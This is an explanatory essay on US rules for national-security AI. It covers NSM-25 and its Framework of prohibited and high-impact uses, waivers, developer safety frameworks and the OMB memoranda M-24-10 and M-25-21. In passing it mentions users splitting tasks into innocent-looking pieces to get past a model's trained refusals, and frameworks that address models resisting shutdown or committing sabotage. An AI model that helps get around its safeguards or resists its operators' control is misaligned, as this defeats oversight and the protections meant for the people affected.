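# Can AI developers rely on the US government's own rules for national-security AI?

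## Who sets the limits when a government uses a company's AI

Governments buy general-purpose AI from private companies for intelligence and military work, and either the company or the government can limit how officials use it. A developer safeguard is a limit the company sets through a usage policy, a contract term, refusals trained into the model, a filter, or monitoring by its staff. A government-side rule is a limit the government sets on its own use of AI through a statute, presidential memorandum, agency directive or guidance. In the United States, developers and officials disagree about whether government-side rules make developer safeguards unnecessary. The rules have also changed. President Biden issued a framework for national-security AI in October 2024, and President Trump rescinded it in June 2026.

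### Five places for a limit

Suppose an intelligence agency runs a commercial language model on a classified network, and an analyst asks it to list the people in several million intercepted messages who criticise a particular official. A limit in the contract, the model's training, a filter, the agency's own policy, or a statute could stop her.

The company could have written a contract term that rules out political surveillance, but it can act on that term only if it learns of a breach, and its staff may be unable to see what happens on the classified network. It could also have trained the model to decline such requests. That training would still apply on the classified network without monitoring, although an analyst may get around it by splitting the task into innocent-looking pieces, and the agency may ask for a version that refuses less.

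A filter is a separate program, often a smaller AI model, that checks requests and answers and blocks some of them. Anthropic (2026), the company that makes the Claude models, describes a plan from October 2024 with four layers: access controls that vary with the type of user, classifiers that filter text in real time, slower monitoring that looks for threats in finished answers, and a procedure for responding when someone gets around the other three. The plan also allowed adjusted safeguards for partners whose trustworthiness and purposes the company had vetted, and a government agency is an obvious candidate. The monitoring layers work only if someone at the company can see what users are doing, which a classified network may prevent.

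A government agency's policy might require a supervisor's written approval before anyone runs a query about citizens, but the people enforcing that limit would work for the agency itself. Congress could prohibit such queries or require a court order for them. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 already requires a court order for much wiretapping inside the country, but Congress wrote it mainly to govern how agencies collect communications. An agency faces fewer obstacles when it uses new software to analyse messages it already lawfully holds.

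### The ranks of legal rules

The government's own rules vary widely in strength. US law ranks them, and a higher rule overrides a lower one. In the table, "outsider" means someone with no role in the government, such as a person under surveillance.

| Rule | Who can change it | How fast | Can an outsider sue to enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitution | Two-thirds of both houses of Congress plus three-quarters of the states; courts can change its reading | Years or decades | Yes, with proof of personal harm |
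| Statute | Congress, with the President's signature or a two-thirds vote to override a veto | Usually months or years | Often, depending on the statute |
| Regulation | The agency that issued it, normally after public notice and comment | Months or years; military functions are exempt from the notice requirement | Usually |
| Executive order | The sitting President | A day | Rarely |
| Presidential memorandum | The sitting President | A day | Rarely |
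| Agency directive | The head of the agency or a deputy | Days to months | Rarely |
| Guidance | The office that wrote it | Days | Almost never |

Suing to enforce a rule is different from suing to overturn one. Outsiders regularly ask courts to strike down a President's order. *Executive Orders* (Richards 2021), a primer for the research service of Congress, explains that they sue the officials who carry out the order, because the Supreme Court held in 1992 that the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute under which people challenge agency decisions, does not let courts directly review the President's own actions.

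Making the government obey an order that protects you is much harder, because presidential orders usually end with a clause denying that they create any enforceable right. If an agency ignored a presidential safeguard on AI surveillance, the people under surveillance would ordinarily have to sue under a statute or the Constitution. They would also have to show that the surveillance had affected them. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court ruled that lawyers and rights groups who feared interception of their calls could not sue because they could not prove it was coming.

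Presidents can make and revoke rules quickly. The Constitution does not mention presidential directives, though the Congressional Research Service (2019) traces general acceptance of them to the Washington administration. An order stays in force after its author leaves office, but Richards writes that the next President can revoke it immediately, without consulting the other branches, unless Congress has put it into a statute. For example, in 1992 President George H. W. Bush ordered most federal contractors to post notices telling employees that they need not join a union. Clinton revoked the order in 1993, George W. Bush reversed Clinton's decision in 2001, and Obama reversed Bush's in 2009.

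Executive orders and presidential memoranda carry the same legal weight, provided each rests on a power the President holds. Richards finds no clear difference of substance between them beyond the title. However, they can differ in how public they are. Federal law requires executive orders to be published unless they bind only federal agencies and their staff, and one scholar whom Richards cites argues that a President can avoid this requirement by giving the document another name. Secrecy matters for AI in intelligence work because people outside the government cannot check whether an agency follows rules they cannot read. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), or NSM-25, came with a classified annex.

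Statutes are more reliable limits, but in security matters a President may claim powers that Congress cannot limit. Courts judge such conflicts using Justice Robert Jackson's opinion in the *Youngstown* case of 1952, which arose when President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a threatened strike. Jackson wrote that a President's power is strongest when Congress has authorised his action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when he acts against its will, because he then has only his own constitutional powers. Truman lost because Congress had created other ways to seize plants and he had not used them. A President who defied a statute on military AI would be in the same weak position. He would argue that the Constitution makes him commander in chief, and Richards notes that courts generally give Presidents more leeway in national security than in domestic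 affairs.

Directives and guidance rank low, but they govern most of an official's daily work, and an employee who ignores a directive can lose a job or a security clearance. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, has shaped weapons programmes since 2012. The weakness is that an agency's leaders can rewrite the directives that bind them.

### National security systems

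Federal AI rules also divide according to the kind of computer system the AI runs on. Congress defined a national security system in 44 U.S.C. § 3552(b)(6), and NIST, the federal standards agency, reprints the definition in its glossary. It takes in any information system that an agency, or a contractor working for one, uses for

- intelligence activities
- cryptologic activities related to national security
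- command and control of military forces
- equipment that forms an integral part of a weapon
- work critical to the direct fulfilment of a military or intelligence mission, apart from routine business such as payroll, finance and logistics.

Systems that handle classified information under the special procedures for it also count as national security systems, whatever their purpose. A payroll program that processes classified records is therefore not exempt under the payroll exception. The definition extends to contractors, so it covers a model that a company hosts for an intelligence agency.

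The AI rules for national security systems come from presidential memoranda and from the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), a White House office, writes the rules for agencies' other systems. A single department can therefore use the same model under OMB's rules to sort job applications and under a national security memorandum to sort intercepted messages. A developer who has read only the public rules for civilian agencies may be relying on protections that don't apply to national security systems.

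### What developers' safety frameworks cover

The largest AI developers publish safety frameworks that list the dangerous capabilities they test for and the precautions they will take. These frameworks deal mainly with outsiders who misuse a model and with models that slip out of human control. The frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not list abuse by a government customer among the dangers the companies track.

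Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from 8 July, has four thresholds. The first covers AI that helps people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, and the second covers AI that helps well-funded teams make new ones. The third covers AI with enough access and autonomy to commit sabotage. The fourth covers AI that automates research so fast that it could threaten international security or upset the global balance of power.

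Anthropic's policy comes closest to addressing government customers in its threshold for automated research. There it recommends that developers show that no users, "including those backed by top-tier states", become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm, and that company insiders up to the chief executive cannot do so either. Read literally, "users" could include an American agency. But the precautions Anthropic attaches only cover theft, tricks that defeat a model's refusals, and its own staff, and it recommends them for the whole industry without promising to follow the recommendation alone. Where the policy mentions AI inside government, the concern is sabotage by the model. Anthropic leaves other harms to its usage policy.

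OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. It also lists research topics, including nuclear threats and models that undermine their own safeguards. State abuse is not listed, and OpenAI's criteria for tracking a risk help explain why. The harm must reach thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Unlawful surveillance that spreads over several years would be unlikely to meet these criteria. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal duties in California and the European Union, adds harmful manipulation and loss of control.

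Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and AI research that could weaken society's control over AI. Google defines misuse as harm by "threat actors" who use a deployed or stolen model. A government could run a manipulation campaign, but the framework has no separate category for government customers that control police and an army. When Google DeepMind (2025) widened an earlier version to cover models that resist control, it described a model interfering with its operators' ability to direct it or shut it down, a scenario in which the operators are the ones who need protection.

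These lists omit the danger of concentration of power. In this dispute, the phrase means that a small group, such as a leader and a few loyal officials, gains control of the state's means of coercion, and courts, legislatures and elections can no longer check that group. Watching a population or using force against it has always taken many people, some of whom refuse, leak or resign. A model that does the analysts' work removes many of those chances to refuse. (Anthropic's phrase "global balance of power" refers instead to rivalry between states.) Company executives can concentrate power too, and critics of developer safeguards object that a private firm should not hold a veto over an elected government.

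### Deferring and the six tests

A developer defers when it drops one of its own limits, or decides not to add one, reasoning that a government rule already covers the matter. For example, a company defers if it leaves a ban on autonomous targeting out of its contract because the Pentagon has a weapons directive, but not if it obeys the directive and keeps its own ban. The broadest form of deferring is an "any lawful use" clause, which lets the government use the AI in any way the law permits.

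How much a developer gives up by deferring depends on the rule it defers to. Six tests bring out the differences:

- Scope: does the rule reach this user, this system and this use? OMB's rules would not touch the analyst's query about critics of an official, because she works on a national security system.
- Legal force: does anyone have to obey it? Guidance can recommend that a person review every AI-generated target list without obliging a commander to arrange it.
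- Interpretation: who decides what the words mean? When the Attorney General issued a memorandum that arguably narrowed President Trump's order on "sanctuary" cities, a federal appeals court refused to defer to it, as Richards recounts, but an agency lawyer's reading of a classified rule may never come before a judge.
- Detection: who would notice a breach? An inspector general with the right clearance may be able to read the logs of a classified system while the company's engineers see nothing.
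- Remedy: what happens after a breach? A company that hosts the model can cut off service, whereas a breach of an internal directive may end in a reprimand.
- Ease of change: who can rewrite the rule, and how quickly? The White House kept its detailed 2024 framework separate from NSM-25 partly because that made the framework easier to amend, according to CSIS's *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, a think tank's guide to both documents.

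Developers' own safeguards fail some of the same tests. Members of the public are not parties to a company's contract with an agency and ordinarily cannot enforce it. Companies also revise their policies often. Anthropic published nine versions of its scaling policy between September 2023 and July 2026, and its board can approve another after consulting a trust that the company set up. Detection is weak here too. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, GovAI, an AI governance research centre, welcomes the policy's new public reports but cautions that they still rely largely on what the company chooses to report about itself.

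## The 2024 framework for AI in national security

NSM-25 originated in Executive Order 14110, a broad directive on AI across the federal government that President Biden signed in October 2023. *White House AI Memo Promises to Balance National Security Interests with Privacy* (Miller and Lennett, 2024) recounts that the order told OMB to write rules for ordinary agency systems and, in section 4.8, called for a separate memorandum on AI in national security systems and in military and intelligence work. Until then, national security agencies had worked under rules that differed from one agency to the next, Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official, wrote in Just Security, an online law and policy journal. The White House released NSM-25 on 24 October 2024 with a companion document, the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security*, which contains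 most of the actual limits.

### What NSM-25 asked of agencies

Much of NSM-25 is about using more AI. The White House told agencies to help AI specialists get visas, ease permits for data centres, protect AI companies from foreign spies and simplify how they buy AI. It also asked the AI Safety Institute, an office in the Commerce Department, to test at least two advanced models before release if companies cooperated. Each agency judged for itself whether a model suited its own national security work, and the Institute had no role in that decision.

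The limits are in section 4.2, which required agency heads to monitor and reduce nine kinds of risk, including physical harm, invasions of privacy, discrimination and lack of accountability. On accountability, the White House acknowledged that existing mechanisms might not adequately address "possible intentional or negligent misuse" of AI, which covers officials who abuse a model as well as those who are careless with it.

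In section 4.2, President Biden required the companion framework, and any successor to it, to include guidance on prohibited uses, minimum practices for high-impact uses, a yearly inventory and a process for waivers. He did not prohibit any particular use in that section, so the bans themselves were in the lower-ranking framework. Departments then had 180 days to issue matching guidance to their components, and several had to report to the President after 270 days and every year for at least five years.

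These duties applied to the intelligence agencies and to any other agency that used AI as part of a national security system. They did not apply to the Executive Office of the President, which includes the National Security Council's staff. Within a week, the Pentagon had gathered representatives from across the department, and an official told DefenseScoop (2024) that the memorandum, its classified annex and the Framework together gave the department 66 actions to carry out.

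### The nine prohibited uses

The Framework opened with a general rule that agencies must not use AI in ways that break domestic or international law or pose unacceptable risk. It then listed nine purposes for which they could not use AI.

| An agency could not use AI with the intent or purpose to | What narrowed the ban |
|---|---|
| Profile, target or track people for exercising legal rights such as speech and assembly | Applied only if the exercise of those rights was the sole basis |
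| Suppress or burden free speech or access to a lawyer | Applied only if done "unlawfully" |
| Disadvantage people by race, sex, religion, disability or another listed trait | Applied only if done "unlawfully" |
| Detect or infer someone's emotional state from data about them | Exempted any "lawful and justified reason" |
| Infer traits such as religion, ethnicity or political identity from biometrics | Applied only if the agency relied "solely" on biometrics |
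| Estimate collateral damage and casualties before a strike | Allowed after rigorous testing, with oversight by trained staff responsible for the estimates |
| Decide a person's immigration classification or admission to the country | Covered only the final determination |
| Circulate reports or intelligence analysis that rest on AI output alone | Allowed if readers got a sufficient warning |
| Take the human out of the loop in a presidential decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons | Covered actions "critical to" informing and executing that decision |

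The phrase "with the intent or purpose to" applied to all nine entries, so each ban depended on what officials intended. Suppose an agency's watchlist model flags members of one religion far more often than other people because of a quirk in its training data. If no official intended this, the ban on disadvantaging people by religion would not apply. Agencies had to address unintended bias under the separate safeguards for high-impact uses, which an official could waive.

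The bans on burdening speech and on discrimination covered only uses of AI that were already unlawful. Repeating the law in a policy still has some value, because an employee can report a breach without having to argue a constitutional case. But it gives little protection when the agency's own lawyers have concluded that a disputed practice is legal.

The word "solely" weakened the ban on political profiling. Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, pointed out in Just Security that agencies can typically name some factor besides a person's speech as the reason for targeting them. Patrick Toomey of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) agreed, writing that officials at the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security had long avoided similar restrictions by adding another reason, however vague.

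Several of the entries only set conditions for use. Military planners could use AI to estimate how many civilians a strike would kill if they had tested it and if trained staff took responsibility for the estimates. An intelligence agency could circulate a report written entirely by AI if it labelled the report clearly enough. Breaking Defense's *How new White House AI memo impacts, and restricts, the Pentagon* (2024) calls the nuclear provision one of the few blanket bans and a restatement of longstanding US policy.

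### High-impact uses and the exception for weapons

Below the prohibited uses came high-impact uses, which agencies could pursue with extra safeguards. The general definition covered AI whose output serves as a principal basis for a decision that could create or worsen significant risks to national security, international norms, democratic values, rights, privacy or safety. Agencies also had to presume that a use was high-impact if the AI controlled or significantly influenced the outcome when they

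- tracked or identified people in real time from biometrics alone, for military or police action
- classified someone as a terrorist, an insider threat or another national security threat, in order to inform decisions that could affect that person's safety, liberty, job, immigration status or constitutional rights
- determined someone's immigration classification
- did anything on OMB's list of sensitive civilian uses, if it took place in the United States, affected US persons or concerned immigration
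- worked with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials that could become weapons by accident
- ran malicious software that could rewrite itself unsupervised with unpredictable results, spread on its own or damage critical infrastructure
- relied on AI alone to produce finished intelligence analysis.

The agency itself decided whether a use met the definition of high-impact. It could also argue that a model did not "significantly influence" the outcome if it only sorted a list and analysts made the decisions. Under that reading, the system would not have been high-impact, so the agency would have needed no waiver and had none to report.

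A single sentence in the framework placed AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems under the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 "and successor or related policies". The White House thus set no minimum standards of its own for these weapons, and any new version of the directive would apply automatically.

The Framework covered AI that helps people choose targets, without being part of a weapon system, but its list of presumed high-impact uses did not include target selection. An agency would have had to conclude for itself that recommending someone for a strike created a significant risk to safety or human rights. That seems an easy conclusion to reach, but the Framework left the classification of a lethal use to the agency proposing it.

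### The minimum practices

Within 180 days, agencies had to begin following minimum practices before using any high-impact AI, including systems they already ran. The first was a written risk and impact assessment. The agency had to state the system's purpose, show that AI was better suited to the task than the alternatives, and document how the system might fail. It also had to judge the quality of the data. If it could not inspect a commercial model's training data, it had to get a sufficient description from the supplier. If the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the remaining risks, the agency "should not" use the AI.

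The next step was testing in a realistic setting. The White House encouraged agencies to run pilots and limited releases before a wider launch. To the extent practicable, a reviewer not directly involved in developing the system then had to evaluate it for the planned use. This reviewer could work for the same agency, and the Framework listed the Chief AI Officer, who manages an agency's AI, as an example.

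Agencies also had to train operators in the system's limits and in resisting automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's answer without checking it. They had to make specific people accountable for decisions based on AI and give staff a protected way to report unsafe or prohibited uses. After launch, they had to keep monitoring the system, hold periodic human reviews and respond to new risks.

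Most of these practices test whether a system works and whether people use it competently. They might well have caught an unreliable tool for estimating casualties, but an accurate tool with an abusive purpose could have passed nearly all of them. Only the risk assessment required anyone to ask whether the purpose was worth the harm, and the agency itself wrote that assessment.

### Waivers, inventories and reports

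A Chief AI Officer could waive one or more of the minimum practices for a particular system for up to a year. The officer had to consult the agency's privacy and civil liberties officials or other relevant officials, but did not need their agreement. The officer also had to find in writing that following the practice would increase risks to privacy, civil liberties or safety, would create an "unacceptable impediment" to critical operations, or would cause exceptionally grave damage to national security. Waivers could be renewed any number of times.

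Chief AI Officers could not delegate the power to waive the minimum practices. They had to report waivers to the department head and the President's national security adviser within three days, and review every waiver each year. Waivers covered only the minimum practices, so prohibited uses stayed prohibited (Liang 2024, *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security*). CSIS observed that the waiver process gave every Chief AI Officer in the national security agencies considerably more power.

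Those officers had conflicting duties. The White House made them responsible for compliance but also told them to promote AI's benefits within the agency and remove barriers to its use. They, or someone they designated, also chaired the board that governed the agency's AI. An officer under pressure to deliver a system on time could therefore decide whether testing would delay it unacceptably.

Agencies also had to make a yearly inventory of their high-impact uses, with the purpose, benefits and risks of each, and send it to the national security adviser. They did not have to publish the inventory, only any categories that department heads added to the two lists and the total number of waivers each year, including how many were still active. Privacy and civil liberties officers had to describe each waiver in the reports they already wrote under a 2007 statute. The statute requires those reports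 to go to committees of Congress, so legislators could have learned the details of a waiver from them.

Reports of misuse stayed inside the executive branch. The Framework asked agencies only to consider having oversight officials send these reports to agency leaders, the Chief AI Officer and, where appropriate, the national security adviser. It did not require anyone to tell the company that supplied the model, so a developer that relied on these rules might not have learned that an agency had broken them.

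### Enforcement and amendment

NSM-25 and the Framework both contain the usual clause that they create no enforceable rights, so if an agency had profiled someone in violation of the Framework, that person could not have sued on that ground.

The Deputies Committee, a National Security Council body made up of departments' second-ranking officials, could update the Framework at a meeting, without the President's signature. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, praised this arrangement in Just Security because it let the rules keep pace with the technology. The deputies could also have used it to loosen or remove any of the nine bans, although NSM-25 required them to keep some guidance on prohibited uses.

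### Example: ranking people at a protest

Suppose an intelligence unit has video and phone-location data from a large, peaceful demonstration. It wants a language model on its classified network to rank all the attendees by how likely they are to be a threat. The Framework applies because the system would handle intelligence on a classified network.

In the simplest version, the model has only a list of attendees and what each person said or carried, such as slogans and signs. It gives higher scores to people with angrier messages. Every input records an exercise of free speech or assembly, so the agency is profiling people solely for exercising their rights. The Framework prohibited this, and a Chief AI Officer could not waive the ban.

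Now the unit has the model also take into account whether each person has an arrest record or has been in contact with someone already under investigation. The ranking no longer rests solely on protected activity, so the ban on profiling no longer clearly applies. The ban on burdening speech applies only if the ranking is unlawful, and the unit's lawyers say it is not. The system still classifies people as possible national security threats, which is a presumed high-impact use, so the agency may run it if it follows the minimum practices.

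The Framework set no minimum weight for the second factor, so a model could base nearly all of each score on attendance and slogans and the small remainder on an old arrest. An oversight official could object that a factor that hardly ever changes the ranking is a pretext, or that compiling the list of attendees was itself tracking based solely on attendance, whatever the agency did with the list later. Both objections are strong, but the agency's lawyers would have ruled on them first, and their ruling would probably have been final.

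The minimum practices could still have stopped the project. Suppose 10,000 people attended and five plan violence. The model catches four of the five and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It flags about 104 people, about 100 of whom are harmless. A realistic test would reveal the error rate, and an agency that assessed the project honestly would have trouble showing that the benefits outweigh the risks to those hundred people.

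A waiver could remove that obstacle. Another demonstration is due in two weeks, and the Chief AI Officer finds in writing that waiting for tests would be an unacceptable impediment to a critical operation. The officer consults the privacy official, waives the testing and independent evaluation for a year, and tells the national security adviser within three days. The unit uses the model, and the officer may renew the waiver after that. The public might see only that the published total of waivers has risen by one.

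The hundred people would probably never find out. The Framework told agencies to notify federal employees when AI contributed to an adverse employment decision about them, and to offer a way to appeal where practicable, but it made no similar provision for members of the public. A developer that had dropped its own ban on political surveillance because the Framework prohibited such surveillance would still have been protected against the first version of this project, but not the second.

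### Reception

In July 2024, before the White House finished the memorandum, a coalition of civil-liberties groups asked for public disclosure of which systems it would cover and for regular, substantive reports to Congress (Brennan Center, 2024). The result disappointed them. Patel wrote that people outside the government could not tell which programmes came under the national security rules and which under OMB's, so they could not assess the protections on any one programme. She also doubted that internal privacy offices could oversee the programmes adequately, since those at Homeland Security had repeatedly failed to stop political and religious profiling.

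Miller's *Biden administration's government guardrails for AI face criticism from advocacy groups* (2024) reported that the ACLU and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, also thought the rules relied too heavily on agencies policing themselves. EPIC, a privacy organisation, made the same complaint in *White House Publishes Memorandum and Framework for Governing the Use of AI* (2024) and added that the provisions on public reporting lacked detail.

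Ashley Deeks, a law professor and former White House lawyer, shared the advocates' criticism. She wrote in Just Security that agencies working in secret should have to justify themselves to someone outside, and that NSM-25 required no report to Congress. She suggested that several agencies jointly review high-impact operations, as they reportedly do for targeted killings and offensive cyber operations. The Framework left each agency to review its own. Rosen was not surprised that the executive branch had kept the power to waive its safeguards, but objected that no outside board would oversee its use of that power.

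DFRLab's *National Security Memorandum (NSM) on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a line-by-line commentary from a research group at the Atlantic Council think tank, is more favorable. Its experts praised the plans for unclassified reports and the role of privacy officials, but thought some of the prohibitions were drafted too narrowly. Patel and Toomey contributed to the commentary, so their agreement on this last point is not independent confirmation.

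Defence specialists tended to judge the rules by whether they would help agencies adopt AI. Michael Horowitz, who had recently left a senior Pentagon post on emerging technology, told Breaking Defense that NSM-25 balanced clear prohibitions with rapid adoption and built on decades of Pentagon experience. CSIS thought that written limits could speed adoption, because officials tend to avoid new tools when they fear breaking rules they have never heard of. FedScoop reported that the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, also welcomed the memorandum. Unlike the ACLU, Brandon Pugh of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, worried that the rules might be too strict. He warned that China would not respect American limits and wanted officials to keep checking that the two lists did not unduly restrict useful work.

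These views conflict less than they seem to. Horowitz and CSIS asked whether the rules would help conscientious officials use AI safely, and the testing and training requirements were a reasonable answer. The ACLU asked what would happen if an agency's leaders wanted to misuse AI. In that case, the rules offered little protection beyond officials who reported to those same leaders.

### What agencies carried out

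The timetable left most of the work to the next administration. Agencies had to appoint Chief AI Officers and set up governance boards within 60 days, by 23 December 2024. The minimum practices were due around 22 April 2025, three months after President Trump took office, and updated data policies were due in July. CSIS had pointed out before the election that many deadlines would fall under a new president, whoever won.

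Agencies did some preparation under President Biden. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office reported that it was writing department-wide guidance for carrying out the minimum practices and certifying compliance, and was building an internal inventory of AI uses. Its compliance statement described work on OMB's rules and NSM-25 together (CDAO, 2024). The intelligence agencies drew up interim guidance on buying and using general-purpose models, dated the same day as NSM-25. The guidance called for lawful acquisition, safeguards for information about US persons and regular reviews, according to an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents (*Common Intelligence Community Interim Guidance*, 2024).

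The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the intelligence agencies, also issued a permanent directive on AI, *ICD 505*. It was signed on 17 January 2025, three days before the inauguration. Under the directive, Chief AI Officers oversee AI in each agency and sit on a joint council. They report on progress to the Chief AI Officer for the whole intelligence community only "upon request".

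President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day in office but left NSM-25 in place. ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025) includes what officials called technical amendments, which aligned the directive with the revocation order and with two others signed the same day on diversity programmes and gender. Officials also wrote in a notice on ODNI's *Policies* page that intelligence community policies were under review for compliance with executive direction.

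On paper, agencies were required to follow the minimum practices for a little over thirteen months before the 2026 memorandum, which EPIC notes rescinded and replaced NSM-25. No waiver totals, departmental lists or inventories under the Framework appear to be public from that period, though a short report on an obscure agency page could easily have gone unnoticed. Agencies never had to publish inventories, and departments had lists to publish only if they added categories of their own. The absence of waiver totals matters more, because the Pentagon, ODNI and other departments were supposed to release them every year. Agencies may have granted no waivers and published nothing, counted their waivers privately, or never applied the practices.

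## White House rules for civilian agencies' AI

In April 2025, President Trump's Office of Management and Budget replaced the Biden administration's rules for agencies' ordinary AI systems, dropping several protections but keeping much of their content, including the basic structure. Agencies must publish some of what they do under these rules, so outsiders can check compliance in a way the 2024 Framework did not allow.

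### From M-24-10 to M-25-21

OMB's director, Shalanda Young, signed the first version of the rules on 28 March 2024. *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024), known as M-24-10, set minimum practices for two kinds of AI. "Safety-impacting" AI could significantly affect such things as human life, the environment or critical infrastructure. "Rights-impacting" AI was a principal basis for decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect on someone's civil rights, opportunities or access to services. From 1 December 2024, agencies had to follow these practices or stop using the AI.

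M-24-10 carried out Executive Order 14110, but it did not lapse when President Trump revoked that order. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* explains that the revocation did not address what agencies had already done under the order. Three days after the revocation, the President signed Executive Order 14179, which directed OMB to revise M-24-10, according to the law firm Akin's summary, *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI* (2025). Ten weeks later, on 3 April 2025, OMB's new director, Russell Vought, rescinded M-24-10 and replaced it with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025).

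| | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Risky uses | "Safety-impacting" and "rights-impacting" AI, with 14 listed purposes for each | "High-impact" AI, with 15 listed purposes |
| When OMB presumes a listed use is risky | The AI controls or significantly influences the outcome | The AI serves as a principal basis for the decision |
| Who can decide that a listed use is not risky | Only the Chief AI Officer, who must tell OMB within 30 days | An "appropriate agency official", who must notify the Chief AI Officer in writing |
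| Minimum practices | Nine, plus six more for rights-impacting AI | Seven |
| Deadline | 1 December 2024, with extensions of up to a year | 3 April 2026, with limited pilots exempt |
| Waivers | By the Chief AI Officer, who must report them to OMB within 30 days | The same |

M-24-10's practices were binding for only four months before M-25-21 replaced them and gave agencies 365 days to meet its own. An agency with an extension under M-24-10 could therefore have run a risky system until April 2026 without meeting either set of practices.

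The change in the second row of the table matters most for borderline systems. Suppose a benefits agency uses a model to rank claims by likelihood of fraud, and investigators open files from the top of the list. The ranking significantly influences who is investigated, so under M-24-10 the system would have been presumed to affect rights. Under M-25-21 the agency could argue that the investigators' own work is the principal basis for any penalty. AI can be part of a sensitive process under M-25-21 without being high-impact, but having a human in the process does not by itself determine whether it is.

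### What OMB kept and dropped

The seven remaining practices are testing before deployment, an impact assessment, continued monitoring, operator training, human oversight, an appeal process, and a way for users and the public to give feedback. An independent reviewer from the same agency must still examine the impact assessment. Agencies must still stop using a high-impact system that does not comply, unless the Chief AI Officer grants a waiver.

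Most of the requirements OMB removed had protected individuals. M-24-10 required agencies to tell people when AI led to a decision against them, such as a refusal of benefits, and to offer a human alternative to the AI where practicable. M-25-21 requires neither. It does give affected people human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate", but someone who never learns that AI was involved may not know there is anything to appeal.

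M-24-10 also told agencies to test whether a rights-impacting system worked worse for some demographic groups, to correct disparities that caused unlawful discrimination or harmful bias, and to consult the communities affected. Under M-25-21, agencies need only describe any data about protected groups and their plans for reducing harms such as unlawful discrimination. M-25-21 also removed several purposes from the list of presumed risks, including election integrity, emotion detection, copying a person's voice or likeness, and child custody decisions. An agency may still have to treat these as high-impact under the general definition.

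Responsibility for the risk also changed. Young's memorandum barred agencies from using AI unless its benefits meaningfully outweighed its risks. Vought's has a named official sign to accept the risk, and encourages agencies to choose someone accountable for the programme's results. The signature makes it easier to assign blame later, but someone in that position also has the most to gain from getting the system running.

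So much survived partly because of laws Congress had passed. The AI in Government Act of 2020 required OMB to issue a memorandum of this kind, and the Advancing American AI Act required agencies to keep inventories of their AI. The new administration could rewrite the practices, but it could not lawfully leave agencies with no guidance or inventories. No comparable statute required the nine bans in the 2024 Framework.

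Neither OMB memorandum prohibits any particular use outright, so OMB's rules were never a substitute for those bans. For example, an agency may use AI to limit the reach of protected speech if the use is lawful and the agency follows the practices for high-impact AI. Like the Framework, both memoranda create no rights that the public can enforce. A company that relied on OMB's rules instead of its own bans would give up restrictions that OMB has never required.

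### Where the rules stop

Both memoranda exclude AI that an agency uses as part of a national security system. The intelligence agencies are also exempt from the minimum practices on their ordinary systems, though OMB encourages them to comply. The Pentagon must follow the practices on its ordinary systems and report waivers, but it does not have to list its individual uses of AI. Young's memorandum, M-24-10, had required yearly public totals for unlisted uses, including how many affected rights or safety. Vought's has no equivalent, so the public now sees less of the Pentagon's administrative AI than it would have under M-24-10.

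The Department of Homeland Security does both civilian and national-security work. It screens travellers, enforces immigration law and responds to disasters, and its Office of Intelligence and Analysis is part of the intelligence community. The White House listed the homeland security secretary among the department heads whom NSM-25 covered.

Suppose the department's border officers use a model on an ordinary network to score foreign visitors, and they usually follow the score. M-25-21 presumes that this use is high-impact, so the department has to test the model, assess its effects, train the officers and offer an appeal where appropriate. The system should also appear in the public inventory, unless it is exempt from disclosure.

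The intelligence office uses a model to screen job applicants. Because the office is part of the intelligence community, it may ignore the minimum practices and leave the tool out of the inventory, even though hiring is also on M-25-21's list and a routine personnel system is not a national security system. If the same software screened applicants for a job elsewhere in the department, they would have more protection.

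If the department then moves the visitor-scoring model to a classified network so that it can draw on intercepted messages, the model becomes part of a national security system and M-25-21 no longer applies. Until June 2026, the 2024 Framework would have filled most of the gap, because it adopted OMB's list of sensitive uses for immigration matters. But the public inventory entry and the visitor's right to human review would have disappeared. NSPM-11, in which President Trump expressed a wish for consistency with M-25-21, now governs such systems.

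The department could even keep the officers' screens on the ordinary network and send them only the finished score. Officials would then have to decide whether M-25-21 covers the decision at the border or whether the whole process counts as part of the classified system. Neither answer is obviously wrong, and a visitor refused entry would probably not learn which one the department chose.

### Inventories and the April 2026 deadline

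Agencies' AI inventories are the best public evidence of what they do with AI. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) required agencies to publish them by 28 January 2026, a deadline that FedScoop reported was delayed by a 43-day government shutdown. Agencies may withhold a use where the law allows, but not to hide a violation of law or avoid embarrassment. They must also name the supplier of a purchased system on OMB's form, so a developer can discover some uses of its products.

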